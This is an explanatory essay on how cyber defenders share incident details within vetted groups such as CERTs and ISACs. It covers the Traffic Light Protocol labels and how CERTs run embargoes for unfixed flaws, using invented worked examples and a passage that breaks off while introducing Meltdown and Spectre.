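# Sharing incident details only among vetted defenders: ISACs, CERTs and the Traffic Light Protocol

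## What a vetted circle is and what it is supposed to achieve

A vetted circle is a group of computer defenders who have passed some check of identity or trust and may therefore see details of attacks that the public may not. Governments and industries have run such groups since the late 1980s, mostly in two forms. A computer emergency response team (CERT) handles incidents and coordinates the repair of software flaws. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a membership body, usually for one industry, that collects and shares information about threats and incidents. Many of these groups use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that sources use to tell recipients how far they may share information.

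Vetted circles exist because a good description of an attack is useful to both defenders and attackers. Suppose a bank's security staff find an intruder who came in through a flaw in its remote-access software, installed a program on several machines and sent customer records to a server abroad. Apart from whatever the law requires it to tell regulators and customers, the bank has three choices.

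A bank that finds an intruder can keep the details to itself. It then repairs its own systems and no attacker learns anything, but the intruder can use the same program and server against the next bank, whose staff have to start from scratch. Mohaisen, Al-Ibrahim and colleagues (2017), in *Rethinking Information Sharing for Actionable Threat Intelligence*, see the harm of this silence in the growing number of breaches that repeat the same methods against the same weaknesses.

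An organisation that has been attacked can publish a report of what it found. Any defender who reads the report can then look for the same traces, but the intruder can read it too. The intruder is then likely to wait, pick a softer target or change tools to get around the defence, which *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls "threat shifting". If the report describes a flaw that many organisations have yet to repair, other attackers can use it to break into them.

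A bank that has been breached can share the details only with a vetted circle, hoping that the other banks hear and the intruder does not. Mohaisen and colleagues accept that a small trusted group lowers the risk of exposure, but they object that it leaves some organisations uninformed because nobody trusts them enough. Those organisations keep running unrepaired machines, which attackers can use against the trusted members.

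The bank can decide separately how widely to share each detail of the incident. Johnson and colleagues outline a rule in which an organisation keeps its most sensitive information internal, gives moderately sensitive information to particular partners, shares low-sensitivity information with a closed community and releases the rest. These choices can also change over time. CERTs often keep news of a flaw within a small group under an embargo, an agreed period of secrecy while the maker prepares a fix, and publish it afterwards.

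### What there is to share

"Incident details" covers several kinds of information, and they carry very different risks.

| Kind of detail | In the bank's case | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators: technical traces that others can search for or block | The address of the server abroad, the fingerprint of the installed file | Search old logs for the trace, block it from now on | The intruder learns which traces to change. Other attackers gain little |
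| Attacker methods | How the intruder moved from one machine to the next | Watch for the same behaviour even after the tools change | Copy a technique that was new to them |
| The flaw used | The bug in the remote-access software | Repair the software or switch it off | Break into anyone who has done neither |
| The victim's identity | The bank's name, its network layout, its security products | Judge how reliable and relevant the report is, ask questions | Pick the bank as a target again, embarrass or extort it |
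| Lessons learned | The alarm went off at night and nobody was on duty | Close the same gap at home | Little, if the lesson is general |

Sedenberg and Dempsey (2018) interviewed 16 security practitioners and experts about American sharing groups for *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Governance Structures*, and report that the groups mostly share indicators. Indicators are comparatively safe to share and machines can act on them directly, but they go stale because an attacker can rent another server. Information about attackers' methods stays useful longer. Johnson and colleagues list as a benefit of sharing that it forces attackers to develop new methods, which is harder than changing an address.

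A leak about the flaw itself does the most damage to third parties. Mohaisen and colleagues point out that after a weakness is discovered, it takes time to repair every system that has it, and in the meantime an attacker can try the same attack elsewhere. The danger grows if the shared material includes a proof of concept, which is working code that shows the flaw can be exploited.

Companies worry about being identified as the victim of an incident. Sedenberg and Dempsey describe two fears, of harm to their reputation and of further attacks if the wrong people learn of a weakness. Leaving the company's name off a report may not be enough to ease either fear. Johnson and colleagues warn that network traces reveal more together than individually, because the connections between them can expose users, the state of particular devices and the security tools in use.

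### From the Morris worm to the ISACs

The first CERT was created in response to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the internet in November 1988. It infected about 6,000 computers, according to Claims Journal (2015). Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimates that the internet then had approximately 60,000 computers, so the worm infected roughly one in ten. William Scherlis and Stephen Squires spent 72 hours answering queries and coordinating the work of researchers at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Six days after the attack, according to Communications of the ACM, they sent a memo to the head of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team" with staff on duty around the clock. Scherlis now calls the worm "a tipping point, when scale overtook trust".

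The idea survived under a different name. On 14 November DARPA's Craig Fields and Larry Druffel, who headed the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed to start a response team in Pittsburgh, which became CERT/CC. In its announcement that December, DARPA (1988) argued that computers and networks had become too diverse for any single organisation to have enough in-house expertise, and that, as with biological viruses, the remedy had to come from an organised community of experts. The new team would maintain a network of contacts among technical experts, site managers, industry, government officers and investigators, and serve as a prototype for similar teams elsewhere.

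ISACs came a decade later and from a different worry, that banks, power grids and telephone networks depended on computers owned by private companies. In the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), President Bill Clinton told his officials to encourage companies to create a centre for "gathering, analyzing, appropriately sanitizing and disseminating" information about threats and intrusions. He left the design to industry and suggested as a model the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had deep technical knowledge and no role as regulator or police. In an annex, he ordered studies of companies' legal liability for sharing information and of ways to share it without disclosure "to those who will misuse it", two problems ISACs have faced ever since.

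The directive envisaged a single centre, but industries built their own. The financial centre dates from October 1999, and NSTAC, the US president's advisory committee on telecommunications, dates the telecommunications centre to early 2000. Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) reported that 19 technology companies had formed the fourth centre. There were 15 by April 2004, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Dacey, 2004), testimony to Congress from its investigative agency, the General Accounting Office. The centres formed the National Council of ISACs in 2003 to work with each other, and it now has 28 member organisations. In 2015 President Barack Obama encouraged the creation of information sharing and analysis organizations, a looser kind of group for companies that do not fit an industry. Groups have since formed around regions and particular problems.

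### How an ISAC handles a report

Sedenberg and Dempsey note that FS-ISAC, the financial industry's centre, is the ISAC people most often cite as a success, so it is a reasonable place to follow the bank's report from start to finish.

The bank has to be a member already. Johnson and colleagues advise organisations to settle sharing agreements in advance so that they don't have to negotiate a contract during an intrusion. Under FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*, the centre vets and approves an organisation before activating its membership. Other circles check people as well as institutions. At REN-ISAC, the ISAC for research and higher education, each university appoints a management representative responsible for information security. Under the 2022 version of REN-ISAC's guide, that representative nominates the analysts and engineers who take part. Groups of individuals can be stricter still.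 Operations Security Trust, a private network of security specialists, doesn't take applications, and existing members instead nominate people they already work with. Sedenberg and Dempsey heard of groups that want two or three members to vouch for a newcomer, and of others that refuse a recommendation from the newcomer's own employer.

This kind of vetting establishes who someone is and, in stricter groups, that colleagues think well of them, but it can't establish that their computers are free of intruders or that they will be discreet. Mohaisen and colleagues therefore want designers of sharing systems to plan for the insider adversary, a participant or participant's employee who misuses what the group shares. ISACs generally address part of this risk by limiting in contracts what members may pass on, and CI-ISAC (2026), an Australian centre, forbids members to use anything they learn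 through it for competitive advantage.

Next, the bank's staff write up what they found: the server's address, the file's fingerprint, an account of how the intruder moved. They should strip some things out first. Johnson and colleagues tell organisations to

- mask the addresses of their own machines, and any ports or protocols that give away which products they run
- cut recordings of network traffic down to the connections that belong to the incident
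- remove personal data that has no bearing on the threat
- replace masked values consistently, so that an analyst can still see that two events involved the same machine

Masking details consistently is easy to get wrong, and mistakes can make the material worthless. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives US companies legal protection for this kind of sharing.

FS-ISAC then builds alerts from members' submissions and sends them out without naming the originator. The *CERES Operating Rules*, which cover its separate forum for central banks and regulators, let users submit incidents anonymously from the start. Anonymity encourages candour because a bank risks less embarrassment, but Johnson and colleagues point out that readers have less confidence in a report from an unknown source. Readers also can't tell whether two matching reports come from two victims or from one victim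 twice, and independent confirmation is a main purpose of pooling reports.

FS-ISAC says it shares information through alerts and longer reports on a members' portal, secure chat channels, twice-monthly calls on current threats, and automated feeds in standard formats that members' security tools can take in directly. Each item carries a Traffic Light Protocol label, and members may not send anything marked AMBER or RED outside the membership. The Australian centre treats lessons learned separately, and says members who cooperate on a problem should share the lessons with everyone else, leaving out any member's sensitive information unless there is an agreement to include it.

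Dacey found that in 2004 trade associations ran some ISACs from their own budgets, while others relied on member fees or federal grants. FS-ISAC had five levels of membership: free, $750, $10,000, $25,000 and $50,000 a year. Only members paying at least $10,000 could join its fortnightly threat calls. The public transit ISAC, which started on a $1.2 million federal grant, charged nothing. These prices are old, but they show that joining a circle does not always give a member access to everything in it.

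### The claim, and four quantities that test it

Johnson and colleagues, quoting the security specialist Tony Sager, write that sharing should allow "one organization's detection to become another's prevention". Publishing incident details could do that too, but a vetted circle is supposed to provide most of the same defensive benefit without tipping off attackers. Whether it does in a given case depends on four quantities.

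The share of exposed defenders that a vetted circle reaches depends heavily on what one counts, where exposed defenders are the organisations that the same attack could hit. Dacey reported that the transit ISAC covered a little less than 5% of American transit agencies, and that those agencies carried about 60 to 70% of passengers. Both figures came from the industry, and his office did not check them. Someone worried about a national shutdown would look at the passenger figure, but an attacker who wants an easy victim can still choose from the other 95% of agencies.

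**The share of those reached who act in time.** An alert doesn't help if nobody reads it, and Johnson and colleagues write that outside information is valuable only to the extent that the recipient has the means to act on it. "In time" means before the attacker arrives, which may be hours for an indicator and weeks for a flaw in widely used software.

**The chance of a leak** is the probability that details from the circle reach an attacker while many defenders are still exposed. It's the hardest of the four to observe, because a member whose mailbox an attacker is reading usually doesn't know it.

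A circle can only share what someone contributes. Members may take information without giving any, which economists call free riding, or they may contribute information too old to use. Mohaisen and colleagues class contributing outdated information as a failure to contribute, even though it would not count as free riding in the usual sense.

The share of exposed defenders that a circle protects is the share it reaches multiplied by the share of those who act in time. Suppose, in an invented example, that a circle reaches 30% of exposed defenders and 60% of those act in time. It protects 18% of exposed defenders (0.30 × 0.60). If publication reaches 70% and 40% of those act in time, it protects 28%. The circle then provides about 64% of the protection that publication would (18/28).

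The higher response rate inside the circle, 60% against 40% for publication, does not by itself show that the circle works. Private warnings may make people act faster, since members have reason to trust the source and to think the warning relevant. But the same figures would appear if circles changed nobody's behaviour, because organisations that join sharing groups tend to be the ones with security staff. Suppose the circle's members, 30% of exposed defenders, would act on a public report at the same 60% rate, and the outsiders whom publication also reaches, another 40%, would act at a rate of 25%. Publication then protects 18% plus 10% of exposed defenders, the same 28%. In that case, the circle protects fewer defenders only because it doesn't reach the outsiders who would have acted.

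Attackers are the reason for having a circle, but the example has so far left them out. To include them, we can take 1,000 exposed defenders and two more invented numbers. Each defender who has not acted in time has a 5% chance of a breach if attackers at large don't know the method, and a 10% chance if they do. The table compares this case with one in which attackers already know the method, so they learn nothing from publication and the risk stays at 5%.

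| Choice | Defenders protected in time | Expected breaches if publicity doubles the risk | Expected breaches if attackers already know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it private | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Tell the circle, no leak | 180 | 41 | 41 |
| Tell the circle, early leak | 180 | 82 | 41 |
| Publish | 280 | 72 | 36 |

If attackers already know the details, publishing is better, because secrecy only keeps defenders ignorant. If publishing would double the risk, sharing within a vetted circle is better as long as nothing leaks, even with only 64% of the protective benefit. In this example, the circle is better than publishing if the chance of a leak is below about 76%, but better than silence only if it is below about 22%. A company that would otherwise say nothing should therefore be much more selective about who is in the circle than one that would otherwise publish.

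Everything above scales with how much members contribute, so if they share only half of their incidents, the circle's average protection falls from 18% to 9%. This does not necessarily favour publication, because a bank that will not tell fellow members would probably not have published the same report. A circle can protect more defenders by admitting more of them, but practitioners told Sedenberg and Dempsey that as a group grows, leaks become more likely and members share less of what is sensitive. That is the judgement of 16 interviewees, not a measured result. FS-ISAC grew from about 200 members in Dacey's count to 7,000 in October 2017, and along the way eight of the largest US banks formed a smaller group of their own.

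## The Traffic Light Protocol: what each label allows and where it fails

Members of a vetted circle often receive reports that other people also need. Under the Traffic Light Protocol, the source of a report marks it RED, AMBER, GREEN or CLEAR to set who else may have it. *Sharing Cyber Security Information* (Luiijf and Kernkamp, 2015), a Dutch guide to good practice, calls this principle "originator control".

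Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre, a government body, devised the labels for its Information Exchanges, closed groups in which officials and the companies running critical services discussed threats. Luiijf and Kernkamp date this to the early 2000s, while Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* gives 1999. BAPCO's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2023) reproduces a text by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) that describes the protocol as in use for "nearly two decades", which fits the early 2000s better.

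Other groups copied the labels and adjusted the wording. *ISTLP* (Stikvoort, 2009) is a version for response teams accredited by Trusted Introducer. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association, then tried to settle on one text. Its working group drafted common definitions at a conference in Seoul in June 2016, and FIRST published them as version 1.0 that August. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022 and replaced version 1.0 on 1 January 2023.

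In version 2.0 FIRST renamed WHITE as CLEAR, added the label AMBER+STRICT, and defined "community", "organization" and "clients" for the first time. The new label cleared up an old confusion about whether AMBER allowed sharing outside the recipient's organisation. In 2009 AMBER covered people in members' own organisations and "constituencies" who needed the information to act. In 2016 FIRST's version 1.0 gave AMBER the heading "restricted to participants' organizations", but the text below it also let recipients tell clients and customers. Even specialists could miss this. *TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022), which explained the change to security staff, summarised the old AMBER as restricted to participants' organisations only.

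### The five labels in use

The table gives the rules from version 2.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*.

| Label | Who may see the information | When a source should choose it |
|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients and nobody else | Nobody can act on it without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | FIRST gives no separate test and treats it as a narrower AMBER |
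| AMBER | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know | Recipients need support to act on it, but spreading it beyond the organisations involved carries those same risks |
| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | It would raise awareness in the wider community |
| CLEAR | Anyone | It carries little or no foreseeable risk of misuse |

RED suits a closed meeting. Under Stikvoort's 2009 rules, guests and visiting speakers had to leave before members discussed RED information. The label also works for a letter or email to named people, but they may not pass the information on, even to a manager or the engineer who would have to make the repair. Luiijf and Kernkamp therefore say that anyone who shares RED information faces the challenge of supplying a related AMBER version that people can act on.

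AMBER+STRICT can keep useful news from people who need it. An intruder broke into AnyDesk, whose software lets support staff control computers remotely. According to BornCity's *AnyDesk hack* (2024), by a technology blogger who had not seen the first notice himself, the German federal information security office, BSI, sent an AMBER+STRICT notice to a small circle of critical infrastructure operators on 29 January 2024. AnyDesk confirmed the break-in on 2 February. Three days later, BSI issued a CLEAR warning that attackers might have stolen signing certificates, which prove that a program comes from its maker, and might use them to pass off malicious copies as genuine. For a week, operators who had the notice could protect themselves but could not warn a client that used the same software. The intruder already knew about the break-in, which is a reason to tell users sooner. But AnyDesk may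 still have been replacing its certificates, and early publicity would have told other criminals that stolen ones might be available.

Ordinary AMBER would have let those operators warn their clients. The Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2024) gives the example of a security vendor that passes an AMBER report to some of its key clients. The vendor may not show the report to a friendly security chief at another company.

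The Belgian centre illustrates GREEN with a conference, where a speaker may present GREEN information to the audience but may not put the slides on a public website afterwards.

CLEAR is the right label when attackers are already active and defenders need to know quickly. In April 2024, BSI (2024) issued a CLEAR warning about a flaw in Palo Alto Networks firewalls, which filter traffic into a company's network. The maker had announced patches for 14 April but had not yet released them. BSI told operators which two settings to check, described interim workarounds, and advised them to look for signs of an earlier break-in.

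### What surrounds the labels

Under FIRST's rules, the source must make sure that recipients understand the labels and can follow them. Hessen3C, the cybersecurity centre of the German state of Hesse, does this by asking partners outside the state administration to sign an undertaking, the *Verpflichtung auf das Traffic-Light-Protokoll* (2022). People who have not committed to the protocol must leave the room while others discuss anything above WHITE. State employees are exempt from signing.

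A source may add its own restrictions, which recipients must follow. BSI's *Merkblatt zum sicheren Informationsaustausch mit TLP Version 17-11* (2017), a leaflet based on TLP 1.0, suggests several for AMBER, such as "only for state organisations" or "only for IT service providers". Another limits the report to the recipient's own organisation, a restriction that FIRST named AMBER+STRICT five years later.

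Anyone who wants to share more widely than the label allows needs the source's explicit permission. The Belgian centre suggests asking the source to change the label or to contact the other party directly. Luiijf and Kernkamp advise recipients in doubt to check with the original provider rather than an intermediary, but that is difficult when a centre such as FS-ISAC has removed the originator's name. The recipient then has to ask the centre, which has to find the originator while the attack is under way.

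FIRST does not regard the protocol as a formal classification scheme. The labels govern who may receive information, but not how recipients should store, encrypt or license it. BSI adds such rules itself. In its 2017 leaflet, it told recipients to encrypt RED and AMBER files, keep paper copies in a locked container and shred them after use. BSI replaced that leaflet in June 2023 with one based on version 2.0 of the protocol. In Hesse, official secrecy markings take precedence over the labels.

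FIRST also doesn't intend the labels to affect freedom-of-information law. A company that gives a public authority an AMBER report therefore can't rely on the label if a journalist requests the file. Any protection has to come from an exemption in the law, and Luiijf and Kernkamp describe workarounds for when none applies. An official can read the document on the company's premises without taking notes away, or the public authorities' representatives can wait outside while the companies talk. An exemption gave Britain's Information Exchanges some protection because the body that hosted them belonged to the Security Service, but a public-interest test could still override it.

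The protocol works best between people. FIRST leaves its use in automated exchanges to the designers of those systems, provided they respect the standard. A program can easily handle a fixed category such as AMBER+STRICT, but somebody must first turn a restriction such as "only for private operators of critical infrastructure" into a list of permitted recipients. FIRST also sets no default for information that arrives without a label. Hessen3C treats it as WHITE, so a source that forgets the label may have cleared its report for public release. Yet Hessen3C promises in the same document to handle other people's information confidentially as a matter of principle.

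### One ransomware report in four versions

An invented case shows the benefits and drawbacks of each label. Criminals break into a hospital on a Saturday night with a password stolen from its outside IT supplier. They use ransomware, a program that encrypts files, to lock the patient records, and demand money to unlock them. The hospital's full report covers its own situation and the kinds of material in the British government's *Cyber threat intelligence information sharing guide*: the attackers' methods, indicators with their timing, and a judgement about the attackers' aims.

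| Version | What the hospital removes | What readers still get | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED | Nothing | The whole report, including the ransom talks and the state of the backups | Eight named people at the national CERT, the health ISAC and the IT supplier |
| AMBER | The hospital's name, the ransom talks, the state of the backups, internal network addresses | The supplier's name, the attackers' server addresses, the program's fingerprint, each step with its time | Staff who need to know at the supplier and the ISAC's 300 members, and those members' and the supplier's clients who need it |
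| GREEN | The supplier's name, exact times, the alarm setting that exposed the intruders | Server addresses, fingerprint, the order of the steps | Peers across the cybersecurity community |
| CLEAR | Server addresses and fingerprint | A general account of the attack and advice on preventing it | Anyone |

The eight readers of the RED version can help the hospital recover, but the supplier's security chief can't show it to the engineers who manage the stolen password. Even a strong RED report therefore leaves the supplier's other customers exposed. The AMBER version fixes that by telling the supplier's clients that their own systems may be open to the same criminals. They hardly need to know which hospital was hit or how its ransom talks are going. Some members will guess the hospital's name anyway, since a hospital that turns patients away makes the local news.

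Defenders lose more when the AMBER version is cut down to GREEN. Removing the supplier's name protects the supplier from other criminals looking for an easy way into its clients' systems, but a client that sees only the GREEN version won't learn that it is in particular danger. It can still search its records for the server addresses and the fingerprint.

A dentist who belongs to no sharing group has to rely on the CLEAR version. It contains useful general advice that exposes no victim, such as requiring a second proof of identity from suppliers who log in remotely, keeping one backup disconnected, and having someone watch alarms at weekends. In a public warning, BSI (2021) reported that ransomware attacks that encrypt data cluster around weekends, public holidays and the usual holiday seasons. But the dentist can't check whether these criminals are already in the practice's network, because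 the hospital has withheld the traces to search for so as not to alert them. Once the criminals have moved to new servers anyway, the hospital has little reason to withhold the old addresses and can reissue them as CLEAR.

### How far AMBER and GREEN stretch

By default, AMBER lets recipients share a report with their clients so that the clients can protect themselves, though many sources probably think it means "this company only". FIRST defines clients as those who receive cybersecurity services from an organisation. For a team with national responsibility, the definition also covers stakeholders and constituents, which can mean much of a country's infrastructure. BSI warned in its 2017 leaflet that an AMBER report without further restrictions might reach many operators through the official distributors.

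Suppose that five of the hospital ISAC's 300 members are security providers, each with 400 clients outside the ISAC who need the report. AMBER allows the report to reach 2,300 organisations, compared with 300 under AMBER+STRICT. The wider sharing helps defence, because a provider can act for hundreds of firms that have no security staff, but it also makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the report, the chance of at least one leak would rise from about 3% to about 20%.

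A report may spread beyond a provider's clients, because they may have clients of their own. FIRST does not require a provider to change the label before passing a report on, so a client that receives it as AMBER could read the rule as permission to pass it on to its own clients. The Belgian centre closes this gap by requiring recipients to relabel AMBER information as AMBER+STRICT before sending it to clients, parent companies or subsidiaries. The same report can therefore spread further through a provider that follows only FIRST's text.

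"Organization" can also be read broadly. FIRST says it can include all the members of an information sharing organisation, so AMBER+STRICT information sent to an ISAC could reach its whole membership, which at FS-ISAC runs to thousands. But the Belgian centre says that a company receiving an AMBER report may not discuss it in an ISAC. These readings can both be right, depending on whether the source addressed the ISAC or the company. A source that means only a company's own staff would do better to say so in writing.

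GREEN has the loosest boundary of any label that restricts sharing. It lets recipients share information within their community, which FIRST defines as a group with common goals, practices and informal trust. That group may include every security practitioner in a country. If the source names no community, recipients should assume the whole cybersecurity and defence community, which has no membership list or entry check. The Belgian centre allows GREEN information to be shared with a conference audience, which may include anyone who bought a ticket. Sharing under GREEN without a named community is therefore closer to slow publication than to sharing within a vetted group.

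LSI's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* (2023), guidance from Bavaria's state office for IT security, defines GREEN much more narrowly. It limits sharing to municipalities and their service providers, and the providers may use the information only for the municipalities they serve. A Bavarian IT officer and a Belgian one could therefore have quite different ideas about whom they may tell about a GREEN report.

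### Mistakes, breaches and the threat of exclusion

Nobody seems to have systematically counted how often sources choose the wrong label or recipients ignore the right one. The evidence consists of individual incidents and visible mistakes, so nobody can say whether these problems affect 1% or 20% of labelled reports.

The best-documented breaches involve software that forwarded files automatically. VirusTotal is a website that checks uploaded files with more than 70 security products and lets paying customers retrieve files that others have uploaded. In March 2022 BSI warned that organisations were automatically or semi-automatically uploading suspicious email attachments to the site, according to *Why you shouldn’t automate your VirusTotal uploads*, a blog post by the security company ThreatDown. Some of those attachments were BSI's own GREEN and AMBER warnings. ThreatDown does not say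 how many, and although the uploads made the warnings available to outsiders, they do not show that an attacker obtained them.

LSI tells municipalities to set up filters that look for labels of TLP:GREEN and higher and keep those files from leaving, while still scanning them for malicious code. A filter that searches only for the official spelling would let through documents whose labels are written differently. FIRST forbids spaces inside labels, but CERT NZ's *Traffic Light Protocol*, the New Zealand response team's guide, prints "TLP: RED" with a space. The Belgian centre in one place writes AMBER-STRICT with a hyphen instead of a plus sign.

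Over-restriction is even harder to count, because people who never received a warning can't complain about its label. The AnyDesk notice is at best one possible case. Sources have a reason to err on the strict side, since a leak can embarrass them, while a warning that reaches an outsider too late seldom harms the source. Strict labels probably hurt small firms outside the sharing groups most.

FIRST attaches no penalty to a breach. The usual defence is that the protocol doesn't need one because violators lose access to future information, and several authorities do threaten this. Under BSI's 2017 leaflet, anyone who breaks the rules receives only WHITE information from then on. LSI similarly limits municipalities that break the rules to CLEAR reports, and it reserves the right to cut recipients off without warning. Luiijf and Kernkamp regard exclusion from meetings as the "stick" that accompanies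 the benefits of sharing, and argue that removing an untrustworthy member can strengthen trust among the rest. That is the judgement of experienced practitioners, but nobody appears to have measured how often groups exclude members or whether the threat changes behaviour.

The threat of exclusion should work well in a small group that meets regularly. Twenty people who know one another can often work out who talked, and each of them loses something valuable if the others stop inviting them. The threat works less well as a report spreads. BSI could spot its warnings on VirusTotal because others can find files uploaded there, but a source can't see that an email has been forwarded. With 2,300 recipients, even a source that discovers a leak may have no idea where it came from. If a provider's client leaked the report, the source can't exclude that client because it never dealt with the client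 directly. It can only cut off the provider, which would also deprive the other 399 clients of warnings, though they did nothing wrong.

The threat of exclusion also doesn't deter people who don't know they are breaking a rule, and whoever set up the automatic uploads may not have known. For them, a filter or better training is more useful than a penalty. Exclusion also weakens collective defence. A municipality that receives only CLEAR reports is easier to break into, so its residents' data are put at risk because an IT officer once forwarded the wrong email. A group can probably accept that risk for one small town. It would find it much harder to exclude the company that runs the national power grid, and that company presumably knows it.

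## How CERTs keep a flaw secret while it is fixed

CERTs handle unrepaired flaws through coordinated disclosure. They tell the makers of the affected products first and the public later, with an embargo in between. The embargo has to last until the makers have a fix, and any delay after that only holds up the users who need to install it. A Traffic Light Protocol label tells recipients who else may see a report but sets no end date, which matters just as much for an unrepaired flaw.

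### From report to publication

Someone, often an independent researcher, reports a flaw. CERT/CC tries to verify the report and then decides whether to help. It turns down some valid reports because the flaw is minor or staff have no time. Under the criteria quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing* (Sridhar, Householder and colleagues, 2021), it gives priority to flaws that affect several makers or threaten safety, critical infrastructure or national security. It also favours industries that are new to handling flaws.

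Staff then look for everyone who has to change something. This is easy when there is a single maker. Art Manion, who managed vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told the US Senate that this case is "largely a solved problem" (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). But many products contain parts from other companies, and a maker may not know that it uses a flawed one. Sridhar and colleagues describe how coordinators searched LinkedIn for engineers who mentioned working with the networking code behind a group of flaws called Ripple20, to find out who used it.

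In Manion's order for telling people, the companies that wrote the flawed part come first, because they can fix it, followed by those that build it into their own products. In rare cases a coordinator also warns cloud services, ISACs and operators of critical infrastructure before publication. A maker that refuses long embargoes may hear only shortly before the public does.

Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes a flaw 45 days after the initial report whether or not the makers have a patch, though it can move the date in unusual circumstances. It announced this rule to a security mailing list in October 2000 (CERT/CC, 2000). A maker with no deadline can put off a repair indefinitely. Sridhar and colleagues cite research by Arora and others, who found that makers release patches sooner once a flaw is public. Some critics thought 45 days too long. Alan Paller, of the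 security training body SANS, told Government Technology that "the bad guys don't need 45 days". That is a good objection if criminals have already found the flaw, but otherwise publishing on the first day would reveal it to them before users had a patch to install.

During the embargo, the makers write and test their fixes. CERT/CC recommends showing them a draft of the public advisory so they can correct mistakes and check that the right person gets credit. The draft may carry a Traffic Light Protocol label. CERT/CC also lets makers negotiate the publication date. On that date, it publishes a Vulnerability Note describing the flaw and any fix, which users still have to install.

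### When attackers already have the flaw

Secrecy protects little once attackers are using a flaw, so CERT/CC's policy lists active exploitation among the reasons for changing the date.

Deciding what to publish is harder. Manion warns that announcing a problem without a defence gives attackers an advantage. The criminals already using a flaw may be a single gang, and a public warning can bring in many others. A CERT can reduce this risk by publishing a workaround, such as a setting to change, as BSI did for the Palo Alto firewalls in 2024. When no workaround exists, it may be better to warn only the most likely targets, privately, for a few days while the maker finishes the patch. That leaves every other user exposed, and the secrecy becomes hard to justify once the attacks spread.

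### Why more makers make secrecy harder

As with a widely shared AMBER report, each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. An embargo also tends to last longer when it involves more makers, because everyone has to wait for the slowest one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each maker has a 0.5% chance per month of leaking the secret, independently of the others. With 10 makers and a 45-day embargo, the chance of a leak is about 7%. With 100 makers it is about 53%. To bring it back to 7%, the CERT would have to publish after four or five days, which is too soon for most makers to write and test a fix. Manion therefore says that cases involving more makers need shorter embargoes, although makers also need the most time in those cases.

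Makers also work to different timetables. In slides for Kernel Recipes 2019, a Linux developer conference, Thomas Gleixner gave the usual embargo for software flaws in the Linux kernel as seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products, normally allows 90 days. A maker that finishes early will usually want to release its patch at once, but that can reveal the flaw to anyone attacking the customers of slower makers.

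### What CERT/CC's emails show

Sridhar and colleagues studied this process using records of 434,000 emails that had passed through CERT/CC since 1993, which staff had sorted by hand into about 46,700 cases. CERT/CC keeps the contents confidential, so they worked only from details such as when each email was sent and how many people received it. They measured the effort in each case by the number of messages, the number of addresses and the days between the first and last email. They then matched the cases to the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's public catalogue of flaws.

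Three quarters of cases involved seven addresses or fewer, while the largest involved 1,222. One case in 2014, about thousands of Android apps with the same flaw, took more than 27,000 emails, and CERT/CC could manage it only by automating the work.

Each additional maker was associated with about 20% more emails in the first year, while a higher severity score made no measurable difference. The average length of a case fell from nearly a year in the 1990s to less than 50 days. Part of that fall reflects a change in what counted as a case, because for several years CERT/CC sent at least one email about every catalogued flaw, however minor. But cases stayed shorter after it stopped, even though emails per case rose again.

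CERT/CC coordinated 5.8% of the flaws published in the national database in 2012 but only 0.2% of those published in 2019, a fall from roughly 300 flaws to about 35 based on the study's totals. The 2019 figure may be somewhat low because staff were still matching recent cases to the database. CERT/CC was more likely to take flaws with published attack code and less likely to take those in products from experienced makers. In 2019, a flaw whose makers averaged 18.5 years in the database was 43% as likely to get CERT/CC's help as one whose makers averaged seven.

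The study measures how much people wrote to each other, not whether attackers learned of flaws early or whether users were safer. The best available evidence on leaks is Manion's recollection. He knew of a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had told privately, in tens of thousands of cases over 30 years. That is a good record, but he could count only the leaks that came to light. Most of the cases also had only a handful of recipients, so the record is weak evidence about a case with 100 makers.

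### Warning the people who run the systems

Somebody has to reach the people running flawed systems, as well as the makers. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You’ve Got Vulnerability*, tested how well CERTs pass on warnings. They notified thousands of parties about security problems in their networks, including industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, and compared the repairs with those in a control group. They sent some warnings straight to the contact registered for a network, and others through national CERTs or US-CERT, the US government's response team. Writing directly to the network's contact, with the details in the message, worked best, but most of those contacted still did nothing.

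The largest obstacle may be getting a message to the right person. In a separate experiment, described in *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016), Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications, and only 2,064 (5.8%) arrived. When an owner read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%, so even if owners had read every report that arrived, only about 2% of the reports sent would have led to repairs. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still exploitable.

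Both experiments concern warnings about existing problems, not embargoes, and a national CERT may have better contacts with a power company than with the owner of a small website. But the results suggest that a CERT can do more good by getting one maker to fix a product than by warning thousands of its users.

### Meltdown and Spectre

The embargo on Meltdown and Spectre shows what can go wrong when many makers depend on one another. Both flaws arise because a processor that would otherwise sit idle guesses what a program will do next and does the work in advance. This leaves traces in its fast memory, which an attacker's program can use to work out other programs' data, such as passwords or encryption keys. Cloud companies were particularly exposed because strangers run programs on the same machines. Repairs needed changes to both the processors' internal code and the operating systems.

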